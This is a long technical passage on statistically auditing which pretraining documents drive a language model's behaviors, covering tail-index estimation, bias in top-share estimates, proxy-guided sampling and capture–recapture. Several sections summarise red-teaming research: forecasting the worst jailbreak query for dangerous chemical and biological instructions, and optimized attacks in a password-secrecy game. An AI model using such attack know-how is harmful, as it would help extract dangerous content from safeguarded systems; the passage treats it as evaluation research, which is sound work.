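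For solar flares, their test of a power law gave a p-value of 1.00, the highest possible, but a direct comparison strongly favored a power law with a cutoff. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can miss a cutoff because it compares cumulative curves. At the far end of the tail, both curves are so close to 1 that large relative differences in tail probability produce only tiny gaps between them. The test is therefore least sensitive to the largest scores, which matter most for an audit. Grosse and colleagues used this test, so their high p-values are compatible with a tail that falls off much sooner than a power law.

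In a likelihood ratio test, the auditor fits a power law and an alternative, such as the lognormal, to the same scores and compares how probable the scores are under each. A positive log ratio favors the power law and a negative one favors the alternative, but *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) cautions that the sign alone is unreliable because the ratio varies by chance. With a few hundred scores, the test will often be inconclusive. Clauset and colleagues point out that this matters most for predictions far into the tail, where models that fit the data equally well can give very different results. An auditor who can't rule out the lognormal should therefore extrapolate with both models.

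### Near-duplicate documents

The standard error of the Hill estimator is calculated as if the scores were independent, but training text contains many copies and near-copies, which tend to have similar influence. When Grosse and colleagues studied replies that repeated famous quotations, such as a passage from the Gettysburg Address, near-identical passages filled the top 100 places in the ranking. If 500 scores came in groups of ten near-copies, they would carry about as much information as 50 independent scores. At an index of 1.28, the standard error would then be 0.18 instead of 0.06.

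A random sample of one document in 200 breaks up most groups of duplicates, because a text with ten copies in the corpus will rarely appear in the sample twice. Text that appears thousands of times is a bigger problem because many copies remain in the sample. A passage with 20,000 copies would contribute about 100. Suppose that all 100 are among the 500 highest scores and the other 400 follow a power law with an index of 1.28. The Hill estimate then falls to about 0.7 if the copies score 50 times the threshold, and rises to about 1.5 if they score 1.2 times the threshold.

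Belzile and Davison found that ignoring dependence made tails look heavier than they were. But they simulated time series in which each value resembled the one before, so the effect may differ in size for copied text.

The auditor can merge near-copies and fit the tail to one score per group. But a passage with 20,000 copies is almost certain to appear in the sample, while a unique document has a one in 200 chance. The fit must therefore give less weight to groups that were more likely to appear, and the total must still count every copy.

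### Sources with different tails

A pretraining corpus combines web pages, books, computer code and other kinds of text, and the distribution of influence on a behavior may have a different tail for each kind. Far enough into the tail, the kind with the heaviest tail supplies nearly all of the most influential documents, however rare it is in the corpus, but the sample may not extend that far.

Suppose the influence of almost all documents follows a power law with a tail index of 3, but one document in 10,000 comes from a source with an index of 1.2, and both power laws start at the same value. The rare source supplies about 12 of the 500 highest scores in the sample, so the Hill estimate is about 2.9. But the same source supplies roughly two thirds of the 200 most influential documents in the corpus, and the top document has more than ten times the influence that the fitted tail predicts.

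Raising the threshold barely helps, because with only the 50 highest scores the estimate falls to about 2.6 with a standard error of nearly 0.4, so the change looks like chance. Goodness-of-fit tests probably wouldn't detect the problem either, since 12 scores out of 500 hardly affect the curve. Fitting each source separately would reveal the difference if the auditor knew which source to separate. An index estimated from 12 scores has a standard error of about 0.35, which scoring more documents from that source would reduce.

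### Noisy scores

Heavy-tailed errors added to the scores, such as those caused by large gradients, can determine the shape of the tail. Errors that multiply the true score are less harmful. If they are independent of the true influence and have a lighter tail, they don't change the tail index far enough out.

Errors in the scores still change how many exceed a given threshold. Suppose each score is the true influence multiplied by a lognormal error, and about two thirds of the scores are within a factor of two of the truth. At a tail index of 1.28, about 48 percent more scores would exceed any high threshold than without the errors. The errors move more documents above the threshold than below it because more documents start below it. An auditor could therefore estimate the tail index correctly and still overstate the amount of influence in the tail.

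### Different behaviors

The exponents that Grosse and colleagues reported differ between queries by more than sampling error alone would easily explain, so an auditor can't assume that an index estimated for one behavior applies to another. Some variation between estimates is still due to chance. If an auditor studied 20 behaviors that all had a true index of 1.28, using 500 scores for each, the lowest estimate would typically be about 1.17. An auditor who concluded from that estimate that the behavior was unusually dependent on a few documents would be wrong.

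Averaging influence over many prompts doesn't avoid the problem. At high enough scores, the tail of the average is as heavy as the heaviest tail among the prompts. But averaging also shrinks the scores of documents that affect only one prompt, so the heaviest tail may begin to dominate only above the highest score in the sample. The fitted index would then be too high.

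## Estimating the influence held by documents not yet found

An auditor with an estimate of the tail index can calculate the undiscovered top share, the fraction of total positive influence held by documents stronger than any in the sample. When the tail is heavy, an auditor who instead measures how concentrated influence is within the sample and assumes the corpus is the same will usually get an answer that is too low.

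### Reading the top share off the sample

The auditor could estimate the share of influence held by the top 1 percent of documents by adding up the top 1 percent of scores in the sample and dividing by the sample total. Taleb and Douady (2014) proved in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* that this estimate is, on average, below the true share, however large the sample is.

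For example, suppose that the scores in a sample add up to 100 and the top documents account for 50 of that. The next document has a one in ten chance of scoring 1,000 and otherwise scores zero, so its average score is 100. Adding that average to both figures gives a share of 150/200, or 75 percent. But the actual share stays at 50 percent nine times out of ten and rises to 1,050/1,100, or about 95 percent, the tenth time, for an average of about 55 percent. Occasional huge overestimates can balance the many underestimates of a sample total because it has no upper limit, but they can't do so for a share, which never exceeds 100 percent.

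Taleb and Douady measured the bias by simulating a power law with a tail index of 1.1, for which the top 1 percent truly hold 65.8 percent of the total:

| Sample size | Average measured share | Median measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.5% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 48.6% | 45.8% |
| 100,000 | 53.9% | 51.6% |
| 1 million | 58.1% | 55.6% |
| 10 million | 59.2% | 57.5% |
| 100 million | 60.7% | 59.4% |

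From these simulations, Taleb and Douady conjecture that the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−(a − 1)), where n is the sample size. At an index of 1.1, scoring ten times as many documents would remove only about a fifth of the bias. At 1.28, that would remove nearly half. Near 2, the bias is already small.

The shortcut works much worse for the 200 or so documents that outrank everything in the running example's sample. They make up one in 5 million of the corpus, and the same fraction of the sample is a single document, so the auditor would have to divide the highest score by the sample total. If one power law covers every document, this typically gives about 1 percent instead of the expected 3.4 percent at an index of 1.28, and about 4 percent instead of 25 percent at an index of 1.1.

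The usual error bars don't solve the problem. *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (Maleki Almani, 2025) proves that the measured share approaches the true share as the sample grows. But its proof that the error can be calculated from a normal distribution requires a finite variance, which means the tail index must be above 2.

### Why pooled corpora look more concentrated

An auditor might measure the top share separately for web pages, books and code, and then average the results. The average can hide much of the concentration.

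Suppose one source has 100 documents, two with an influence of 100 and 98 with an influence of 1. A second source has 100 documents with an influence of 1 each. The top 1 percent of each source is a single document, which holds 34 percent of the influence in the first source and 1 percent in the second. The average of these two shares, weighted by each source's total influence, is 25 percent. But the top 1 percent of the combined collection is two documents, both from the first source, which hold 50 percent of the combined influence.

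Taleb and Douady prove that the pooled share is never below this weighted average. The top documents of each source together form one possible selection from the pool, and the pool's own top-ranked documents hold at least as much influence as that selection.

Pooling samples from a single source also raises the measured share on average, because smaller samples underestimate it more. Suppose a developer scores 100,000 documents for one model and 10 million for its successor. If the tail index is 1.1 for both, the average measured share of the top 1 percent rises from 54 to 59 percent even though influence is no more concentrated. Taleb and Douady make the same objection to claims about rising wealth inequality that compare measured shares without adjusting for sample size.

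### From the tail index to a share

Taleb and Douady recommend estimating the parameters of the tail first and calculating the share from them. For a pure power law with minimum value L and tail index a above 1, the calculation has three steps:

1. The fraction of documents above a value x is (x/L)^(−a). Setting this equal to q gives the cutoff for the top fraction q, which is L × q^(−1/a).
2. The documents above any cutoff average a/(a − 1) times that cutoff. The top fraction q therefore contributes q × L × q^(−1/a) × a/(a − 1) to the average over all documents, which is L × a/(a − 1).
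3. Dividing the first quantity by the second leaves q^(1 − 1/a), which is Newman's formula for the top share.

Since a single power law probably doesn't cover a whole corpus, the auditor can apply it only above the threshold. Of the roughly 100,000 documents in the corpus that exceed the threshold, about 200, or one in 500, also exceed the highest score in the sample. If S is the share of total positive influence held by all the documents above the threshold, then

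undiscovered top share ≈ S × (1/500)^(1 − 1/a)

The second part, the extrapolation factor, is in general (1/k)^(1 − 1/a), where k is the number of scores used to fit the tail. It doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, because doubling the corpus would double both the number of documents above the highest score and the number above the threshold.

The auditor still has to estimate S, and taking it directly from the sample would reintroduce the bias that Taleb and Douady describe. It is better to estimate the sums below and above the threshold separately. Scores below the threshold can't be extreme, so their sum in the sample is reliable. For the scores above it, the auditor can replace the sample sum with the one that the fitted power law predicts, which is k × a/(a − 1) times the threshold.

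For example, suppose that the positive scores below the threshold add up to 20,000 times the threshold. At an index of 1.28, the predicted sum above it is 500 × 4.57, or about 2,290 times the threshold. S is then 2,290/22,290, or 10.3 percent. The extrapolation factor is 25.7 percent, so the undiscovered top share is about 2.6 percent. The table compares this calculation with the pure power law:

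| Tail index | Share of the top 200 if one power law covers every document | Extrapolation factor | Undiscovered top share in this example | Corpus maximum as a multiple of the sample maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.28 | 0.02% | 3% | 0.13% | 10 |
| 1.28 | 3.4% | 26% | 2.6% | 63 |
| 1.1 | 25% | 57% | 12% | 120 |

With a pure power law, the highest estimate is about 1,400 times the lowest. Measuring the lower scores reduces that ratio to about 90. The index still has a large effect on the estimate, but it no longer determines how much influence the ordinary documents have.

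These shares are the average influence of the top documents divided by the average total. A corpus of a billion documents is a finite draw from the power law, so it has the same bias as a sample. At an index of 1.1, the top 200 documents would hold only about 13 percent of the influence in a typical corpus. The 25 percent figure is higher because it depends on a few corpora that contain an enormously influential document. At 1.28, the typical share is a little under 3 percent.

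The number of documents above the highest score is also an average, and the actual number will be between about 5 and 740 in 95 percent of audits. Their share of the influence varies much less, because the strongest few documents hold so much of it. Under a pure power law with an index of 1.28, the top 5 documents would hold 1.5 percent of the total and the top 740 would hold 4.6 percent.

The highest score helps narrow this range. At an index of 1.28, the highest score is typically about 130 times the threshold. If it were 750 times the threshold, the fitted curve would imply that only about 21 documents in the corpus exceed that score, and the estimated share in the example would fall from 2.6 to 1.6 percent.

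### What economists do with the same formula

Economists have a similar problem, because household surveys rarely include the richest families. *Estimating Wealth Distribution* (2018) fits power laws to German survey data and a magazine's list of rich people to estimate the share of wealth held by the richest 1%. Maximum likelihood, the method behind the Hill estimator, had the smallest average squared error of the three methods tested on 1,000 simulated samples of 5,000 values each. An auditor can use the same method but usually has no equivalent of the rich list.

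Economists also use the share formula in reverse. *Efficient Minimum Distance Estimation of Pareto Exponent from Top Income Shares* (2019) describes studies that calculated the tail index from the shares of income held by the top 0.1 percent and the top 1 percent. If the top 1 percent of documents held 20 percent of the influence and the top 0.1 percent held 10 percent, then 0.1^(1 − 1/a) would equal one half, and the index a would be about 1.43.

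An auditor could compare such an index with the Hill estimate. A large disagreement would suggest that the power law doesn't hold over the whole range. The ratio of two top shares doesn't depend on the total, so documents with scores near zero don't affect it. But both shares come from the sample and tend to be too low, so the comparison is only a rough check.

### Carrying the error through

Extrapolation magnifies errors in the tail index. This is easiest to see in an estimate of the corpus's highest score. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) gives a formula that Weissman proposed in 1978 for the value exceeded by a small fraction p of cases:

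value ≈ threshold × ((k + 1) / (p(n + 1)))^(1/a)

For one document in a billion, the term in parentheses is about 100,000, so at an index of 1.28 the value is about 8,000 times the threshold. The auditor could also multiply the highest score in the sample by 63, but that score varies a lot by chance, whereas the threshold has a standard error of only about 3 percent.

*Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) shows that far into the tail, error in the estimated index dominates the error in Weissman's formula. In the running example, the standard error of the value's natural logarithm is about

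ln(100,000) / (a√k) = 11.5 / (1.28 × 22.4) = 0.40

A 95 percent confidence interval therefore extends a factor of about 2.2 in each direction, from roughly 3,700 to 18,000 times the threshold.

The standard error depends on the size of the corpus only through a logarithm, so a corpus ten times as large would raise the error by only a fifth. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) states that the estimate approaches the true value in large samples only if the logarithm of the extrapolation distance becomes small compared with √k, where k is the number of scores in the fit. The number of scores in the fit therefore matters more than the number of documents left to score, provided that the power law holds over the whole extrapolation.

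The same error affects the undiscovered top share. As the index rises from 1.17 to 1.39, the ends of its 95 percent interval, the share of the top 200 documents falls from 11 to 1.3 percent under a pure power law and from 5.9 to 1.4 percent in the example with measured lower scores.

Both intervals depend on the tail being a power law. With the lognormal from the previous section, which typically produces the same Hill estimate of 1.28, the example's undiscovered top share falls from 2.6 to about 0.9 percent. With a power law that stops at 1,000 times the threshold, it falls to about 1.2 percent. Both shares are below the 95 percent interval for the pure power-law tail, although 500 scores would rarely be enough to rule out either alternative. An unseen source with a heavier tail could raise the share instead, and planted documents may not belong to the fitted tail.

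Teams that have scored different parts of a corpus can reduce sampling error by combining their tail estimates. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* recommends combining estimates of extreme quantiles with a weighted geometric mean, which means averaging their logarithms. Weissman's formula raises a number to the power 1/a, so the logarithm of its result changes in proportion to 1/a, and errors in the teams' estimates of 1/a can cancel. Pooling assumes that the parts have the same extreme quantiles, which the teams can test.

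### Why uncertainty raises the expected share

A fall in the tail index raises the top documents' share of influence more than an equal rise lowers it, so errors in the index don't cancel out. Suppose an auditor knew only the published exponent for the shutdown query and considered its two readings, tail indices of 1.28 and 2.28, equally likely. Under a pure power law, the top 200 documents' expected share would be the average of 3.4 percent and 0.02 percent, or 1.7 percent. Averaging the two indices first and putting the result, 1.78, into the formula would give 0.12 percent, about 14 times too low.

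Taleb and Douady prove that averaging the index before calculating the top share always gives too low an answer. They calculate that a standard error of 0.3 in the index can add 25 percentage points to the share. This is about right for the top 1 percent at an index of 1.3. The top 1 percent hold 35 percent at that index, 18 percent at 1.6 and, in the limit, 100 percent at 1.0. The average of the last two is 59 percent, which is 24 points above the share at 1.3.

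Ordinary sampling error has a smaller effect. With 500 scores and an index of 1.28, it raises the expected share of the top 200 from 3.4 to about 4 percent. The effect is much larger when the auditor has few scores or can't choose between thresholds that give different indices.

Taleb and Douady suggest either using an index near the low end of the plausible range or, more rigorously, averaging the share over all plausible indices. The low end suits an auditor who wants a cautious figure, but it overstates what the auditor should expect to find. The average is better for deciding whether a further search is worthwhile. But it can hide a split like the one in the shutdown example, where the share is either several percent or almost nothing, so the auditor should also report the separate results.

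### Forecasting how much text to scan

Grosse and colleagues used their fitted power laws to decide how many sequences to score. They could find influential sequences with little computation by first filtering the training text for words in the query, but this favored sequences with similar wording. Scanning unfiltered text avoided this bias but required far more computation. They therefore calculated how many unfiltered sequences they would have to scan to find 10 at least as influential as the top 10 from the filtered text.

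The calculation uses the fitted tail to find the chance that a random sequence reaches the required score, then divides 10 by that chance. Suppose the required score is 50 times the threshold and one sequence in 10,000 exceeds the threshold. With an index of 1.28, about one sequence in 1.5 million reaches the required score, so the scan has to cover about 15 million sequences. With an index of 2.28, it has to cover about 750 million.

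Grosse and colleagues found that the number of sequences needed varied considerably between queries, but that about 5 million would be enough for most. They then scanned at least 10 million in their remaining experiments. This was a sensible use of a fitted tail, but it is weak evidence that such a fit can be extrapolated to a whole corpus. The fits came from a scan of about 5 million sequences, so for most queries the forecast hardly went beyond the data. The auditor in the running example has to extrapolate to a corpus 200 times the size of the sample.

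### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues extrapolated over similar distances, but from queries instead of documents. They converted the probability p that each query would draw out a bad response into a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each score. To make their forecasts, they extended a straight line through the ten highest scores.

The main test used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The queries asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a lognormal model to all the queries instead of only the highest-scoring ones, was too low 72 percent of the time. Fitting only the highest-scoring queries therefore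 made low forecasts less common, as extreme value theory would suggest.

Some errors were very large. The average forecast was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are sampled.

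They also forecast the combined risk of getting at least one bad response from a large number of queries. This is closer to what an auditor needs, because it depends on many queries together. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the lognormal method. The combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to get a bad response, just as many weakly influential documents can together produce a behavior.

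### An independent test of the query forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the same forecasting method on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. They used prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

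In one case, the researchers used 250 prompts to predict the worst result among another 2,050. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the larger set was only about eight times the size of the smaller one. They chose this case to illustrate a large error, so it isn't typical.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into several parts. One is sampling noise, which tends to make the forecast too high because of how the method assigns a rarity to each of the top scores. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low less than half the time. Another part comes from curvature in the tail. The forecast tends to be too low if the tail is heavier than the straight line assumes, and too high if it is lighter.

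The forecast can also be too low when the larger set contains a rare kind of input that the sample lacks. The researchers created this situation with a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. If a model's scores on common prompts reveal little about its scores on rare ones, no method can forecast its scores on the rare prompts from the common prompts alone.

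They addressed this by fine-tuning the model until its highest scores followed the line, which reduced the squared forecast error in the password game by a factor of about 60. An auditor can't do the same, because the audit is meant to explain the behavior of the model as it was originally trained.

### What carries over to documents

Documents have two advantages over queries. The running example uses 500 scores instead of ten, so chance has less effect on the fit. A random sample from the corpus also has the same distribution as the rest of the corpus, which Jones and colleagues had to assume for future users' queries.

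The auditor would lose the second advantage by sampling a public dataset that only resembles the training text. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common overall measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme values.

The method needs only a small change. A straight line on Jones and colleagues' plot corresponds to an exponential tail, which is lighter than a power-law tail, so a line fitted to the raw influence scores would tend to give forecasts that are too low. The logarithm of a quantity with a power-law tail has an exponential tail, so an auditor should fit the line to the logarithms of the scores instead.

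The hidden-group problem also applies to documents, and it may be worse for them. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a substance from a single instruction, so the queries were probably more alike than real prompts are. A pretraining corpus mixes many kinds of text, so it is more like the WildChat prompts, for which the forecasts were consistently too low.

The forecasts would also not be accurate enough to estimate the share of influence held by undiscovered top documents. At an index of 1.28, the most influential document in the corpus should be about 63 times as strong as the most influential one in the sample. If an error in the index made this figure ten times too low, the auditor would be using an index of about 2.9 and would predict a share close to zero for the top 200 documents. If the error made the figure ten times too high, the index would be about 0.8, which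 implies an infinite mean.

The choice of behavior measure also adds uncertainty to the estimate. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation for several wordings of the query.

An auditor can test the extrapolation within the sample. For example, the auditor could pick 25,000 of the 5 million scores at random, fit the tail to the highest 100 of those, and predict the highest scores among all 5 million. This is also a 200-fold extrapolation, but the auditor can check the prediction against the actual scores. Repeating the test with other random subsets would show how often the prediction is too low and by how much.

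Success would still not guarantee that the next 200-fold step works. One of Schwarzer and Niekum's tests measured how likely a model was to begin its reply with a harmful word, and each forecast covered a set ten times the size of the sample. The forecasts were too low on average with samples of 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A correction based on the smallest samples would have made the forecasts from the largest ones worse.

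## Searching selectively and correcting for the selection

Most documents in a random sample have almost no effect on the behavior, so the auditor uses nearly all the available computation measuring documents that barely matter. In a two-stage design, the auditor gives every document in the corpus a proxy score, then computes the full influence of a sample that favors high scores. Scaling up this sample would overestimate the total influence, because the sample contains too many influential documents. The auditor therefore has to correct for each document's chance of selection.

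### Proxy scores and their blind spots

The proxy that needs the least compute is word overlap with the prompt and reply, which Grosse and colleagues used to filter text. Kowal and colleagues cite experiments in which BM25, a word-overlap score used in search engines, matched or beat influence methods at tracing factual answers to training text. But word overlap misses text that makes the same point in other words.

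Embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search that compares embeddings can find paraphrases, but Kowal and colleagues warn that embeddings often reflect only surface similarity when the network captures little meaning. The search also misses documents that influence a reply without resembling it.

A harmfulness classifier flags dangerous or offensive text on any topic, so it would probably miss the description of living with chronic illness that ranked high for the shutdown reply.

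A concept direction is a pattern in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as being "evil". The simplest version of this proxy measures how strongly a document activates the pattern. In a test by Kowal and colleagues on 1,000 fine-tuning examples, this measurement took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. It worked well when the training text resembled the test questions. Training on faulty solutions to mathematics problems also made the model's answers more evil, but the solutions themselves don't look evil, and the "evil" direction sometimes failed completely to pick out the harmful examples.

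A proxy has to be cheap because it runs on the whole corpus. In the running example, a full score costs one cent per document. A proxy at a twentieth of that price would cost $500,000 for a billion documents, ten times the cost of fully scoring the 5 million in the sample. To cost no more than the sample, the proxy must cost at most 1/200 as much per document as a full score.

### Dividing by the chance of selection

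The standard correction is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952. If document i has influence yᵢ and inclusion probability πᵢ, then

estimated total = sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the scored documents

The estimator is unbiased. Document i adds yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and zero otherwise, so its average contribution is πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ, and these averages sum to the true total over the corpus. *Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods* (2020) calls the general technique inverse probability weighting. Under uniform sampling in the running example, every πᵢ is 1/200, so the formula multiplies the sample total by 200.

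The auditor can make each document's inclusion probability proportional to its proxy score, but documents with very high scores may then get values above 1. *Exponential inequalities for sampling designs* (2020) describes the usual remedy, which is to set those probabilities to 1 and recompute the others. The auditor then always scores those documents and counts each one once.

Suppose a corpus has five documents with a total influence of 100, and the auditor can score only one. The table shows the estimate from each possible selection.

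| Document | Influence | Estimate under uniform sampling (20% chance each) | Chance of selection using the proxy | Estimate using the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 300 | 50% | 120 |
| B | 20 | 100 | 25% | 80 |
| C | 10 | 50 | 10% | 100 |
| D | 6 | 30 | 10% | 60 |
| E | 4 | 20 | 5% | 80 |

Both methods give an estimate of 100 on average, but the standard error is 104 under uniform sampling and 22 with the proxy, even though the proxy is imperfect. If each document's chance of selection were exactly proportional to its influence, every selection would give an estimate of 100.

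Suppose the proxy swaps documents A and E, giving A a 5 percent chance of selection and E a 50 percent chance. Half of all audits select E and estimate a total of 8. One in 20 selects A and estimates 1,200. The average is still 100, but the standard error is 255, more than twice that of uniform sampling. In the 95 percent of audits that miss A, the auditor has no sign that anything is wrong.

### Giving every document a chance

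If document A had no chance of selection, the estimate would average 40 instead of 100, however often the auditor repeated the audit. Dividing by the inclusion probability can't correct for a document that is never sampled, so a hard filter, which scores only the documents above some proxy cutoff, can't support an estimate for the whole corpus.

A tiny chance of selection isn't much better, because the document then rarely enters the sample and gets a very large weight when it does. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) proposes raising the smallest probabilities to a minimum value when calculating the estimate, without changing how the sample is drawn. This limits the weights but introduces a bias. With a minimum of 20 percent in the example where the proxy ranks A too low, the standard error falls from 255 to 65, but the average estimate falls from 100 to 47. This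 bias is a problem for an audit because it understates the influence of documents that the proxy overlooked.

Raising the actual chance of selection is safer. In the running example, the auditor could draw 2.5 million documents at random and use the proxy to choose the other 2.5 million. Every document then has at least a 0.25 percent chance of selection, half its chance in a purely random sample. The standard error is at most about 1.4 times that of the random sample, however bad the proxy is.

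The benefit depends on how many influential documents the proxy misses. In the corpus where 100 exceptional documents account for half of the influence, a random sample has a standard error of 71 percent of the total. Suppose the proxy flags 10 million documents, and the auditor scores 2.5 million of them plus 2.5 million drawn at random from the whole corpus. If the flagged documents include all 100 exceptional ones, the standard error falls to about 9 percent. If they include only 80, the standard error is 45 percent, and the 20 that the proxy missed account for 97 percent of the variance. About 95 percent of audits find none of those 20 and give an estimate that is about 10 percent too low on average. An audit that finds one of the 20 typically estimates almost three times the true total.

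The cost of the proxy can cancel out this benefit. The concept-direction proxy might cost $500,000, and the full scores cost another $50,000. For the same $550,000, the auditor could score 55 million randomly chosen documents. The standard error would be about 21 percent, lower than the 45 percent from the proxy that misses 20 documents.

Selective sampling also loosens the limit the auditor can place on how many documents are stronger than any in the sample. If every document has at least a 0.25 percent chance of selection, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1,200 documents outrank the highest score, compared with 600 for a random sample. With a good proxy the true number is probably much smaller, but the auditor can't prove this without knowing how the proxy ranks the strongest documents. A tail fit must also weight each score by 1/πᵢ, because selective sampling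 overrepresents high scores.

### How many documents to score

Importance sampling is the general name for drawing from one distribution to estimate something about another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions, an accurate estimate takes about e^D draws. For an audit,

D = sum over documents of sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/qᵢ)

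where sᵢ is a document's share of the total influence and qᵢ is the chance that a single draw selects it. D is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when the two sets of numbers are identical.

If 10,000 documents out of a billion share all the influence equally, each has a share sᵢ of 1 in 10,000. Under uniform sampling, each document's selection probability qᵢ is 1 in a billion, so sᵢ/qᵢ is 100,000 for each influential document and the auditor needs well over 100,000 draws. If a proxy makes each of them 100 times as likely to be selected, the ratio falls to 1,000 and the auditor needs well over 1,000 draws.

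The formula is much less useful when a few documents dominate. In the corpus with 100 exceptional documents, e^D for uniform sampling is only about 1,600, but a sample of that size would almost certainly contain none of the 100. Chatterjee and Diaconis add a margin for this that depends on how much ln(sᵢ/qᵢ) varies, and here the margin is very large.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition. For an audit, it requires that the documents holding nearly all of the influence each have a ratio sᵢ/qᵢ that is small compared with the number of draws. In the running example, the ratio for each of the 100 exceptional documents is half a percent divided by one in a billion, or 5 million, so the auditor needs many times 5 million draws. If a proxy makes those documents ten times less likely to be selected than uniform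 sampling does, the auditor needs many times 50 million.

Beh and colleagues also prove that a sampling method can fail where plain random sampling works if the method selects the important cases much less often than random sampling does. For example, suppose one random draw in a million finds an influential document, but only one proxy-guided draw in 100 million does. Ten million random draws would find about ten such documents, while ten million proxy-guided draws would probably find none.

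An auditor can't reliably detect this failure from the sample's own error bar. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the usual variance estimate eventually becomes small whether or not the estimate itself is accurate. In one of their simulations, it remained fairly small up to a million draws while the actual error was large. They suggest measuring the fraction of the total weight that comes from the single heaviest draw, averaging it over repeated samples, and accepting the estimate only if the average is below a threshold such as 1 percent. But they also give an example where this check fails, which is almost the same as the corpus of 1,000 documents at the beginning. A sample that misses the exceptional document has equal weights, so the estimate appears reliable.

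### Measuring rare violations at Pinterest

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses this design to estimate what fraction of views go to content that violates its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It has run daily for more than a year and works as follows:

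1. Existing safety models give each item a risk score. An item without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content can still enter the sample.
2. The system draws items with probability proportional to viewsᵛ × (scoreᵍ + ε). The exponents v and g control how strongly it favors widely seen and risky items, and the small constant ε gives even low-scoring items some chance.
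3. A language model that can also read images decides whether each sampled item violates the policy. Staff check its decisions against expert labels.
4. The system divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, then reports the estimate with a 95 percent confidence interval.

In three policy areas, using the risk score made the fraction of violating items in the sample 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high as sampling by views alone. A good proxy might give a corpus auditor a similar gain.

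The reported cost savings come mainly from replacing human reviewers with the language model, which lowered the cost per thousand labels by about 95 percent and made labeling about 15 times faster. Selective sampling also reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision, but Dobi and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the money it saves. An auditor couldn't get the same savings from model labels, because a language model can't determine a document's influence by reading it.

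Pinterest's problem is also easier because Pinterest knows the most that each item could contribute before it draws the sample. An item either violates a policy or doesn't, and Pinterest logs exactly how many people saw it. An auditor doesn't know a document's influence until after scoring it. Dobi and colleagues warn that even at Pinterest, a few heavily weighted items can dominate a day's estimate when violations are rare.

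They also tested the sampling on 300,000 simulated items, where it gave narrower confidence intervals than sampling by views. But they chose a distribution of risk scores under which only about three in a million violating items would score below 0.1 out of 1. The simulation therefore hardly tested the most dangerous case for an audit, an important item with a very low score.

Before switching to a new scoring model, the Pinterest team computes the estimate with both the old and new scores and checks that the results agree within statistical error. An auditor could draw samples using two different proxies and compare the totals in the same way. A disagreement would reveal a problem, but if both proxies missed the same documents, the totals could agree and still be too low.

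### What two searches both missed

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many items neither found. Biologists developed it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing some, then checking how many of a second catch have marks. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects inspectors missed, treating each inspector's findings as a separate catch. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to AI agents whose logs are incomplete.

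An auditor could use it to estimate the number of documents with influence above some level. Suppose a search by word overlap finds 60 such documents, a search by concept direction finds 50, and 30 appear in both. If the searches are independent, the word-overlap search should find the same fraction of all such documents as it found of the 50, which is 30/50, or 60 percent. The total is then 60/0.6, or 100. In general,

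estimated total = (found by search 1 × found by search 2) / found by both

Together, the searches found 80 different documents, so about 20 remain unfound. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses the Chapman version, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. This gives an estimated total of 61 × 51/31 − 1, or about 99. The Chapman version also gives an estimate when the searches have no documents in common.

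The estimate is too low when both searches miss the same kinds of documents. Suppose there are 200 such documents, and half of them look so unlike the behavior that neither search can find them. The searches perform as before on the other 100, so the auditor still estimates a total of 100 and believes that 20 documents are missing, when the true number is 120. The error is smaller if each search finds the unusual documents a tenth as often as the others. On average, the first search then finds 66 documents, the second finds 55, and 30.3 appear in both, which gives an estimated total of about 120 instead of 200.

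The error arises because documents that are easy for one search to find are also easy for the other. The searches then overlap more than independent ones would, which makes both seem more thorough than they are. Word overlap and embeddings probably miss many of the same documents, since both measure resemblance to the reply. A proxy search is best paired with a random sample, because the sample's chance of including a document doesn't depend on what the document looks like. But a sample of one document in 200 would contain on average only one of the 200 influential documents, so the overlap would usually be zero.

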